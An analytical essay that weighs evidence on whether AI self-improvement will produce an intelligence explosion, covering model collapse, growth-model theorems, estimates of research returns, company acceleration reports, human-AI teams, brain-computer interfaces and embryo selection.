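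Other sceptics rely on the historical record. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, found no AI system in the sixty years since Good's essay that had kept improving itself without people. Attempts produced small gains for one or two cycles and then stalled, and people conceived every major advance in AI model design from 2023 to 2025. He also pointed out that yearly spending on AI research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on a well-known test of general knowledge fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. The test scores are poor evidence because the best models were already close to the maximum of 100%.

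The rest of his case was soon out of date. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how the company's staff went from writing all their own code, to copying short snippets from chatbots, to using agents that write and edit whole files. By August 2026, AI was doing about a quarter of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision. Nobody has yet shown a loop that runs entirely without people, so El Louadi's narrowest claim still holds, but it now applies to the last stage of a process that is well under way. The next section examines whether that process is speeding up or slowing down.

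### Models that learn from themselves

A different objection is that a model trained on its own output drifts instead of improving. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, give the mathematics. Let Q be the probabilities that a model assigns to different texts, and train a successor R on texts that the model generates. The standard training objective gives the successor an average loss of

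H(Q) + D(Q‖R).

H(Q) is the randomness in the old model's output, which the successor can't change. D(Q‖R) measures how far the successor differs from the old model, and it is zero only when they are identical. The best successor under this objective is therefore an exact copy, since the objective doesn't measure whether a change is an improvement.

A model trained on a limited number of samples from its predecessor won't be an exact copy of it. Suppose a model gives heads and tails equal chances and generates 100 coin tosses, of which 54 are heads. A successor trained only on these tosses will give heads a 54% chance, and the next model will have no data to correct this to 50%. Zenil and colleagues measure diversity by the chance that two random outputs differ. With N samples per generation, diversity falls on average by a factor of 1/N of its current value each generation. At 100 samples,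 about 37% of it is left after 100 generations and less than 1% after 500. Eventually, the model predicts only heads or only tails. Researchers call this kind of degeneration model collapse.

Surprisingly little outside information can prevent it. Zenil and colleagues correct an earlier, stronger version of the argument, which required that the share of outside data in training never fall towards zero. In a simplified model without sampling noise, the original error still disappears completely if the share is a half in the first round, then a third, then a quarter and so on. If the share falls faster, to a quarter, a ninth, then a sixteenth, half of the error remains.

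The information doesn't have to come from people either. A chess program can generate all its own games and still improve, because the rules determine who won. A proof checker can reject a bad proof even if the model assigned it a high probability of being correct, and a clock can measure whether a rewritten program runs faster. Companies that train AI on tasks with checks like these aren't running the closed loop the equation describes. AI's success in mathematics is what you would expect on this account, since mathematics has some of the best checks.

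Zenil and colleagues accept all this. They say the newest systems, including Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra, are no longer purely statistical language models and are better candidates for the kind of discovery that self-improvement requires. Their experiments on 26 smaller models tested how well the models predicted sequences of digits, not whether the models could improve themselves.

The remaining part of the objection is that success can be hard to judge. An intelligence explosion would have to spread into fields that lack a reliable test of success, and the AI would have to improve its own tests as it went. If it also judges those improvements, its scores may rise only because it agrees with itself more. This is Ashby's problem of selection again. It could confine rapid self-improvement to mathematics, programming and similar fields for some time, although AI software development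 is largely such a field.

### Whether the change would be abrupt

The most influential case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan (a computer scientist at Princeton) and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that people will stay in control of AI and that it will transform the economy over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean minor.

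Narayanan and Kapoor start from the steps between a laboratory result and its effects on society. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people learn to use them. Finally, organisations and laws have to change, which is often the slowest step because many parties must agree. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of the delay are well known. A more capable model speeds up only the early steps. For this reason, they don't expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence. Many limits on what AI can do lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

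They have some evidence for the gap between AI's abilities and its effects. Almost a year after ChatGPT began offering models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a scenario of the next five years that proved very accurate about the technology but, as he later conceded, mostly wrong about its effects on society. Lee Vinsel told a meeting of historians that people were adopting generative AI in an entirely ordinary, even boring, way (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, How to Think About Technology, 2026).

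AI's achievements in 2026 don't refute any of this. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in advance that people shouldn't doubt their view because of a new breakthrough or adopt it because of a disappointing model. This position is consistent, but it means that only evidence about AI's use and effects can count against their view, and that evidence comes in slowly.

Critics have mostly attacked the word "normal". *ai is not normal technology* (2026) accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Growth that later accelerates sharply can also start slowly. *is ai as normal technology a misnomer* points out that Narayanan seems to expect that within a few decades AI could replace people in much of what they do. If so, he is describing something close to a soft takeoff, and his disagreement with Vinge is partly about how long a threshold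 may take to cross.

The argument also has a gap when applied to the intelligence explosion. Most of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe arise when a technology passes from its developers to hospitals, courts or government offices. An AI company that uses its own model for research avoids nearly all of them. At Anthropic, AI reached its quarter share of research and development within months, much faster than electricity spread. The delays could still protect the rest of society from sudden change, but they can't do much to slow the loop inside the company.

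Narayanan and Kapoor have become more open to this possibility. In 2025 they wrote that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, but conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. In his July 2026 lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He said that people should take the possibility seriously but that he wasn't very worried about it, because nothing a company achieves in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. In the Persuasion interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he said he still expects the transformation to take decades. According to their *At a glance*, he and Kapoor published early evidence in August, from two case studies, that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

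The view in "AI as Normal Technology" gives less help with very long projects than its name suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor don't predict that progress will stop once AI is far more advanced than today, and they say they don't know what comes afterwards. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for factories but could not have foreseen computers. A person planning for 2150 would therefore face a prediction horizon even if every change along the way were gradual.

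## Whether AI research by AI speeds up or fades

AI already does part of the work of building better AI, but ideas in AI research probably get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Progress will accelerate if AI's contribution outweighs this growing difficulty, and fade if it doesn't. In the growth equation, r represents this balance, and 1 is the dividing line. But progress in the equation is smooth, while AI companies improve their systems one round at a time.

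### Why the length of a round matters

Ord compares the improvement loop to a microphone 30 metres from its own loudspeaker. The howl grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time the sound takes to return to the microphone. These steps are too short to hear, so a smooth equation describes the howl well enough, but a round of AI improvement can last months.

If dA/dt = A² and A starts at 1, smooth growth takes A to infinity at time 1. If the gain of A² instead arrives only at the end of each round, and each round lasts one unit of time, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in five rounds, and it remains finite after any number of further rounds. To reach infinity by a definite date, infinitely many rounds must fit into a limited time, so the rounds have to keep getting shorter.

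Ord's theorem states exactly what this requires. Let Tₙ be the generation time of round n, and Aₙ the level AI has reached by the end of it. Then A reaches infinity at a definite date if and only if

- the sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and
- Aₙ eventually passes every finite level.

A process that easily meets one condition but narrowly misses the other does not reach infinity. In one of Ord's two examples, the generation times are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and each round multiplies A by 2 to the power A. If the first round takes a year and A starts at 1, A is 2 after the first round, then 8, then 2,048, and after four rounds, which take just over two years, it has 620 digits. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so only finitely many rounds fit before any given date and A never becomes infinite.

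In the other example, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is barely shorter, and adds only 1/n to A. All the rounds together take about 100.6 years. A gains only about 516 in the first century, but becomes infinite seven months later.

Most people would find the process that never reaches infinity far more alarming, so the theorem is little help in judging danger. It does show that a growth curve can reach infinity only if rounds of improvement can become arbitrarily short. Ord thinks this is very unlikely. An AI system can redesign its scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools, within seconds, but that is a small part of what makes AI better, and the gains would soon run out. Improving pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, takes months. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

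The largest training runs now last three months or more. Chan and colleagues suggest that a company could shorten the wait by continuing to improve the same model after its main training, or by training more efficiently so that each level of ability takes less time to reach. They add that nobody knows how much either would help.

If generation time has a minimum, growth can't reach infinity in a finite time, but it can still be faster than any exponential, as it was in the sequence that began 1, 2, 6, 42. This combination is a rare exception in the smooth equations, but when rounds have a minimum length, it happens whenever the gain per round rises more than proportionally with A. Li and colleagues found much the same when they added a fixed delay to the growth equation, so that better software enlarges the research workforce only after a company has deployed it. Any delay removes the infinity,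 whatever the value of r. With a three-month delay and r at 1.39, the number of doublings itself doubles about every 6.4 months in the long run, so software that had doubled ten times would have doubled twenty times about half a year later.

Ord thinks a calmer course is plausible, in which each round of research improves AI by a fixed proportion. Progress would start at the exponential pace of human research and speed up as AI made the rounds shorter. Once the rounds could get no shorter, progress would continue at a faster exponential pace, then level off as AI approached a ceiling. That ceiling might be well below the limits of physics, since the best possible neural network on silicon chips may be far from the best possible mind. But Ord considers even a constant tenfold speed-up dangerous.

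### Estimates of diminishing returns

The main evidence on r comes from a 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which Chan and colleagues use in their calculation. Ho and Whitfill compared growth in research effort in three subfields of AI with improvement in software over the same period. They measured effort by counting the different people who had published papers in each subfield. Estimates of this kind measure software by training efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a system to a given level.

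Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, all above 1, where progress accelerates. But the 90% intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last lies entirely above 1, and the second ranges from a quick fade to explosive growth. *Appendix*, an online note on how research labour turns into better algorithms, gives three other estimates of about 1, 1.5 and 1.6 for gains in efficiency alone.

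Li and colleagues turned the first of the three intervals into a probability distribution. On their assumptions, r has a 74% chance of being above 1. Even proof that it is would leave the date very uncertain. The median wait until the model reaches infinity would be 17 months, with a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The average wait would be infinite, because an r only just above 1 produces an extremely slow explosion and these cases raise the average without limit.

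The estimates could also be wrong in ways the intervals don't show. Ho and Whitfill's data come from years in which computing power grew very quickly, and some ideas help much only when there is a lot of it. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains in large training runs than in small ones. Some of the progress attributed to researchers in these estimates may therefore have come from more computers. This is probably the most serious problem, because a software-only explosion is by definition one in which the stock of computers hardly grows.

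Most estimates leave out what companies do to a model after pretraining, which biases r the opposite way because this work has become a large source of improvement. Counting authors could push r in either direction, depending on whether neighbouring fields that contributed ideas grew faster or slower than the one studied. Economists have mostly tested the equation on technologies that improve by a few per cent a year, so nobody knows whether it still works when software doubles in months.

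The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more doubtful about an explosion. They found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has cost more than the last, according to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a November 2026 post on the blog Noahpinion. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. But harder-to-find ideas alone wouldn't stop the loop, as the example of computer chips showed.

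### Computing power for experiments

If a company replaces a few thousand researchers with a few million AI systems, it will have about a thousand times as many researchers sharing the same computers for experiments. They will have less computing power for experiments than before, because the AI researchers run on computers too. They will do a thousand times as much thinking, but how much that helps depends on how far thinking can replace experiments.

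Whitfill also studied this in a 2025 paper with Cheryl Wu. Chan and colleagues report that the answer depends on how large an experiment must be to be useful. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that an explosion through software alone is impossible. More efficient software doesn't solve this by itself, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and for the full-sized training run by the same proportion. The company then trains a bigger model and needs bigger experiments to learn anything about it.

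If small experiments are enough, limited computing power need not block the loop. Researchers can already predict some features of a large model from very small ones, and a large automated workforce might improve these predictions. But small experiments would have understated the transformer's advantages. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and say that only more data will settle the matter, which seems right.

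Forethought considers fixed computing power and long training runs the two major obstacles, but thinks there are plausible ways around both. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates the loop with a constant amount of computing power for experiments, while the AI workforce grows in proportion to the quality of its software. The outcome depends heavily on how much faster progress becomes when AI first takes over the research, and on whether later returns speed it up further or slow it down. The simulation shows what follows from a given rate of return, but the historical rate comes from a period when labour and computing power rose together, so it may not apply when only labour rises.

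### Data and tasks that resist automation

AI companies may also run short of training data. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to sustain even today's pace of progress past 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for a system that is better than they are. Training on tasks whose results can be checked reliably avoids this problem in mathematics and programming, and largely in AI research too. Biology is harder because experiments on cells are slow.

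The loop could therefore have enough data to continue while other abilities lag. Ord points out that even unlimited computing power might not make today's kind of AI good at work whose results can't be scored cleanly.

Some research tasks may also stay with people. If people still do a tenth of the work, research can speed up at most tenfold, but the cap rises to a hundredfold once their share shrinks to a hundredth. That is roughly why a 2026 study by Tom Davidson and three co-authors found that automation could in principle set off an explosion despite such bottlenecks, provided it advanced quickly enough in both software and hardware research. Chan and colleagues, who cite the study, add that there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow research.

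The evidence on AI's skill at research is mixed. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which AI was better than human experts, at least in some situations, at predicting which research ideas would work. An automated system has generated research ideas, run experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can be more lenient than the main programme. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers finish in hours or days.

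*Lossy self-improvement* (2026) argues that models will become central to building new models, but that friction will reduce the gain from each round, so in hindsight progress will look closer to linear than exponential. This could well be true, though listing sources of friction can't show that together they slow self-improvement enough to have that effect.

### Naam's estimate and the replies

In September 2026, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam tried to estimate the loop's strength in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He calibrated a model to the best data he could find and concluded that the loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Measured on the same scale as r, where 1 is the break-even point, its strength would be 0.1 to 0.2, far below Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. Naam expects AI to do its own research eventually, but doubts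 that this would lead to runaway progress without a major conceptual breakthrough.

Much of Naam's evidence is about how AI performs inside AI companies, where he thinks it does worse than on public tests. On OpenAI's internal research tasks, its models succeeded without human help 86% of the time when the task would take a person less than 15 minutes, and 80% of the time when it would take about 15 minutes. By contrast, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time on METR's programming tasks that take people three hours. Naam also notes that a chart from Anthropic shows AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of the company's research and development tasks, but completing none of them entirely by itself.

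AI's success rate at OpenAI in July was about the same as over the first seven months of the year, which counts against the view that AI will soon take over the work. But staff choose which tasks to give to AI, and they presumably hand over harder ones as the models improve, so the success rate could stay flat while the models got much better. Staff may also step in to save time when the AI would eventually have succeeded.

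Another of Naam's findings bears on how strong the loop is. OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. If the number of experiments rises as a power of the number of tokens, these figures give an exponent of about 0.1, so doubling the experiments would take about a thousand times as many tokens. In Chan and colleagues' example, the corresponding exponent for research labour, λ, is 1.40, so doubling the labour multiplies the rate of progress by 2.6.

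The two exponents measure different things, and a count of experiments doesn't measure their quality. Some of the extra tokens may have gone into better code or choosing which experiments to run. OpenAI also had a limited number of computers to run them on. But if computing power were the bottleneck, you would expect a large rise in AI activity and a small rise in experiments, as happened here, so the finding deserves more attention than the headline figure of five to ten.

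In October, Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* considered whether sheer numbers of agents could make up for this. In the clearest experiments with larger teams of AI agents, the gain on hard problems grew at best with the logarithm of the number of agents, which is too weak to sustain the loop. Going from a million agents to a billion raises the logarithm by only half, while in Chan and colleagues' example, making software a thousand times better makes the next proportional improvement about a thousand times harder to find. Naam accepts that more agents solve many problems faster but doubts that they solve much harder ones, and he says there is less experimental data than he would like.

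Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* is more hopeful about large teams. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message each other and rewards them for reaching goals together. In September, around 10,000 of its agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. Earlier attempts at teamwork between agents had mostly failed, so experiments on older systems may understate what the new ones can do. But somebody would have to give the same problem to teams of different sizes to find out what the last 9,000 agents added.

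*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes at length a reply from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research is much like mathematics. In both, AI can check its answers, practise thousands of times, and combine persistence with wide knowledge to find many results that people have missed. He estimates that an automated researcher working around the clock at ten times human speed would do about 50 times as much work a week as a person. This answers the doubt about whether AI can do the research, but not the doubt about computing power, because an experiment that needs a thousand chips for a week still needs them when the researcher thinks ten times faster.

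### What the companies' figures measure

Naam also argued in September that the pace of AI progress showed no sign of speeding up. That changed in November, when METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. In a July note, two METR researchers had explained that they study recursive self-improvement to forecast what AI will be able to do, and in particular whether to expect an acceleration. METR (2026) published the note alongside a longer paper with seven other economists.

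With access to Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It established that growth in computing power for training had not sped up, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If both figures are right, AI's help alone has raised the pace of improvement to about 1.8 times its earlier rate.

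This is the best evidence so far that the loop has begun to speed up progress at a leading company, but it is much weaker evidence that progress will keep accelerating. Even if r is below 1, a company will speed up while it hands its research over to AI, because the handover adds to its workforce, but this can happen only once. A loop that sustains itself would keep accelerating after the handover was complete. METR also relied on Anthropic's own index of capability, and whether progress on an index has doubled depends partly on how the index spaces its points. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

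OpenAI's figures are more dramatic. The company published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly its models predict text they have not seen, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post of 22 November. METR used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and calculated that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The usual formulas relating loss to the size of a training run would suggest a slowdown.

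The text was OpenAI's own code, so the record covers only one kind of prediction. It doesn't separate AI's contribution from those of human researchers and additional computers, and a sevenfold faster fall in loss doesn't mean that the models' abilities are growing seven times as fast. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, so the company seems to think the avalanche hasn't happened yet.

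Google DeepMind reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

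In an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. His remark is newer than the report but vaguer, and the head of an AI company has reasons to sound confident. Both statements could also be true. AI may have become important to the work as the work got harder, which would have kept progress steady without speeding it up. Naam mentions that Anthropic has similarly reported that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining the present pace.

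Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if a sufficient speed-up is either observed or expected. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed from current ones. The announcement is evidence of what people with access to unpublished data believe is coming. It adds no new data, so it would be a mistake to count it alongside METR's assessment as a second observation of the same thing.

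So the evidence at the end of 2026 favours some acceleration, at least at Anthropic and in OpenAI's pretraining, and AI is probably the main cause at Anthropic. DeepMind's steady index is a reason to doubt that every company with capable AI gets the same boost. None of these figures gives a value for r under full automation, because no company has fully automated its research.

### How anyone could tell

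The most useful missing figure is probably how much extra AI labour improves research results when computing power stays fixed. A company could measure this by giving similar research teams the same computers but different numbers of agents, and comparing the improvements they found. It could also test whether ideas that look good in small experiments still do in large ones. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, since estimates of r depend on that split.

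Ord suggests that companies should report their generation times too. If the rounds stop getting shorter, an important source of acceleration has gone, even if each round still brings large gains. He is wary of relying on the length of the tasks AI can complete, because this measure could go to infinity if AI stopped making mistakes on the kind of tasks tested, without becoming infinitely capable.

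He also warns that growth figures from a limited period can't prove that an explosion is under way or rule one out. If a measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, the measure would stay finite at every date, though many people would see an approaching infinity in those numbers. A slow stretch doesn't rule out an explosion, since faster growth later could make up for it.

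Li and colleagues calculated how many improvements an observer would have to see to tell acceleration from steady exponential growth. They assumed an ideal observer who knows the starting pace and exactly how strong any acceleration would be, and who sees every improvement when it happens. The table shows the number needed for at most a 5% chance of error, whether growth is accelerating or exponential, in the example where r is 1.39 and software at first doubles about every 4.5 months.

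| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Expected time to see them | Average time then left before the model's infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

If progress consists of many small improvements, the observer can recognise an explosion while most of it is still to come. With a few large improvements, the observer finds out too late for the answer to be much use. If each one doubles software quality, for example, progress is already about ten times as fast as at the start by the time the observer can be confident.

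Real observers are worse off. If they don't know the starting pace, they may need about 1.6 times as many improvements, although Li and colleagues haven't proved this figure. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of observations is enough to rule it out. People outside the companies see finished models and occasional reports, which combine many small improvements into a few large steps. Outsiders are therefore nearer the bottom of the table than staff who see each change.

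Li and colleagues also calculated when a response would have to begin. If improvements come as doublings, a response that takes twelve months to prepare must start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months to have a 95% chance of being ready before the model's infinity. The example begins with a doubling time of 4.5 months, which is already too late.

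## How much people can be amplified, and how soon

Twelve months is very little time for intelligence amplification. A child with improved genes needs about twenty years to grow up, and nobody knows how to make an adult much more intelligent. The method that works today is to give people better tools, and the best of these is now AI.

### People working with AI

Chess players have thoroughly tested Vinge's idea of teams of humans and computers. In 1998 Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov, another leading grandmaster, in a match in which both used computers. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3 because the machines cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. The amateurs were better at judging which program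 to trust in each position.

Human help continued to improve chess programs' play for perhaps fifteen years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. But the programs kept improving while people didn't, and by the late 2010s the best programs were so strong that overruling one was usually a mistake. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use computers, nearly all top-level games now end in draws.

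Experiments in other fields show a similar pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, teams of people and AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Much depended on which one that was. In one experiment, people classified photographs of birds with 81% accuracy, an AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. In another, an AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and the two together with 69%. People who are bad at a task are also bad at noticing when the AI is wrong, so they overrule it at the wrong times. Teams did better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions, but few of the experiments tested creative tasks.

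Later trials used language models. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,298 people in Britain on medical scenarios. The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they received the full description directly. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people who used a search engine or any other method they chose. Doctors also gained little from GPT-4 in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh and colleagues, 2024), scoring 76% with it and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored about 92%.

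AI helped much more at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 776 employees developed product ideas, and one person with AI did about as well as two people without it. The experiment didn't test AI working alone, so it doesn't show how much the people added.

All these trials used models far weaker than the best ones of 2026. Practice and better software might fix some of the problems, for instance if the model asked about symptoms a patient forgot to mention. But a stronger model will also outperform the person more often, and in those cases adding the person tended to make results worse. AI research hasn't reached that point yet. People still steer or contribute to most code changes at Google DeepMind, so people working with AI there presumably still do better than AI alone.

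### What brain implants read

A brain-computer interface might make people better partners for AI by connecting the two more closely. Today's most capable implants record from the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, and software decodes the user's attempted movements.

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a long test in a user's home. The participant is a 45-year-old man who is paralysed and barely able to speak because of ALS, a disease of the nerve cells that control movement. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. When he tries to talk, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he is attempting, and a language model picks the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000.

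He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years while working full-time. He rated 53% of his sentences as exactly right the first time and corrected another 13%. In tests where he read set sentences, the system got over 99% of words right at about 31 words a minute when he tried to speak aloud. When he only mouthed the words, he reached 50 a minute with 96.5% right.

Other implants let people type by attempting finger movements. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) gives a top speed for one such system, and Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) gives one for Musk's company. The table compares these speeds with those of the speech implants and with the ordinary speeds in *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*.

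| Way of communicating | Words per minute |
|---|---|
| Typing implant, Brown University | 22 |
| Typing on a phone | 36 |
| Typing implant, Neuralink | 40 |
| Speech implant, Card and colleagues | 56 |
| Fastest speech implant | 78 |
| Ordinary conversation | 160 |

The fastest speech implant had a vocabulary of only 1,024 words and, according to *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, got a quarter of the words wrong. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that Neuralink is aiming for 140 words a minute.

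These are wonderful results for people who can't move or speak, but healthy people would gain almost nothing from them, because they can already dictate to a phone at conversational speed. They would gain almost nothing from cursor control either. Healthy people using a mouse transmit 8 to 10 bits a second. The man in the study by Card and colleagues managed 2.9, though Tesla Mag reports that several Neuralink users have reached the mouse range and one has passed 10.

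Medical use is just beginning. In March 2026 China approved NEO, which Dhawan (2026) describes in *China’s First Commercial Brain Implant Shows Why Neurotechnology Needs Governance* as the first invasive implant for movement that doctors anywhere may use outside a trial. Its eight sensors sit on the brain's outer covering and control a robotic glove. A patient in Shanghai received the first one in July, according to China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026). Neuralink said in November that it had permission to start the US trial that could lead to approval, as Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. More than 30 people, all with serious medical conditions, have taken part in Neuralink's studies so far.

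### Whether thinking is the slow part

A faster implant helps only if people have more information to send. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) doubts that they do. He starts from a survey by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, who found that people act at about 10 bits a second in tasks as different as typing and memorising, which is like choosing one of 1,024 options every second.

The measure counts only choices that change the result, so hitting a key harder or blinking between keystrokes adds nothing. A very fast typist enters about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, for a total of about ten bits a second. The senses take in about a billion bits a second, according to Zheng and Meister's figures in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026).

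*From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) estimated that English conversation carries 13 bits a second, using a language model to take account of context. A higher estimate, 39 bits a second across 17 languages, takes account of only the preceding syllable, but listeners can usually guess more from the rest of the conversation. If people talk at 160 words a minute, 13 bits a second is about 5 bits a word, so the man with the speech implant was sending roughly 4.5 bits a second. An implant that matched ordinary conversation would nearly triple his rate but would not let a healthy person communicate any faster than they already do by talking.

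Jiang explains the low rate with a Rubik's cube. A skilled solver makes only a few decisions a second about which face to turn. Each turn also requires dozens of muscles to work precisely, but the spinal cord, the practised hand and the cube itself handle that. More electrodes can read the decision sooner and more reliably, but the solver still has to make the next one. Zheng and Meister joke that typing through an implant with a huge number of channels might eventually be as fast as a phone call.

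Sauerbrei and Pruszynski have objected that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which carries far more information. This could matter for someone who wants to operate a robotic arm with great skill, but it doesn't help much with keeping up in research, where people would be contributing deliberate thought.

A better objection is that all these rates come from behaviour, and people might have a faster stream of ideas that they never express. Jiang accepts that nobody has measured it. Even if it exists, the user would have to recognise each decoded idea and confirm that they meant it, or the computer would act on passing thoughts. Paradromics' *Clinical Study* gives 200 bits a second as a record for the company's implant, but for the same reason, this device rate doesn't mean that a person could form and approve intentions that fast.

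Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, puts the limit into a simple model. Let Φ be the brain's own processing capacity and F the flow of information between brain and machine. The brain has to handle that flow, so F can't exceed Φ. If the amount of deciding that is really the person's own is some increasing function g of the two, then

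g(Φ, F) ≤ g(Φ, Φ),

no matter how powerful the machine is. The conclusion depends on Kitamura's assumption that a decision is yours only if your brain does the crucial part of it. Someone who is happy to let the machine decide faces no such limit, but then the machine is in the lead. Kitamura's way out is to enlarge the brain with lab-grown brain tissue, which raises Φ itself. He admits that a large enough addition might change who you are.

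Benson-Tilsen also thinks ordinary implants are a weak method, because nobody knows how to write software that would do something useful for the neurons connected to it. In his *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he prefers to use electrodes to connect brain areas to each other, or one person's brain to another's, because neurons can already make use of other neurons. He guesses that a major effect would take more than a million connections. Current implants provide fewer than ten thousand, and their electrodes kill more neurons than they record. His *FAQ* adds that each tenfold increase in electrodes may take several years of research.

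Neuralink's head surgeon, Matthew MacDougall, is also discouraging about making brains more adaptable. Olson quotes him as saying that he can't see electrodes reaching enough of the brain "in our lifetimes", and that drugs such as LSD are more promising for that kind of research. One commenter on *We have to Upgrade*, a 2023 post about merging with AI, thought implants might matter more as lie detectors. If American and Chinese leaders could prove they were telling the truth about an AI treaty, that might do more for human control than typing any faster would.

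### Choosing among embryos

Reprogenetics changes who is born rather than altering adult brains. In the simplest version, which is already on sale, a couple goes through IVF, a company reads each embryo's DNA and calculates a score for a trait, and the parents choose the embryo with the best score. Some companies now do this for IQ, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026).

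Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated how much embryo selection could raise IQ in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). The expected gain is the standard deviation of the embryos' predicted IQs multiplied by the number of standard deviations by which the best embryo is expected to exceed their average. With ten embryos, that number is 1.54. Shulman and Bostrom assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which requires a genetic score that captures half the variation in IQ. Siblings share much of their DNA, so only about half of the variation the score captures is found between embryos from the same parents.

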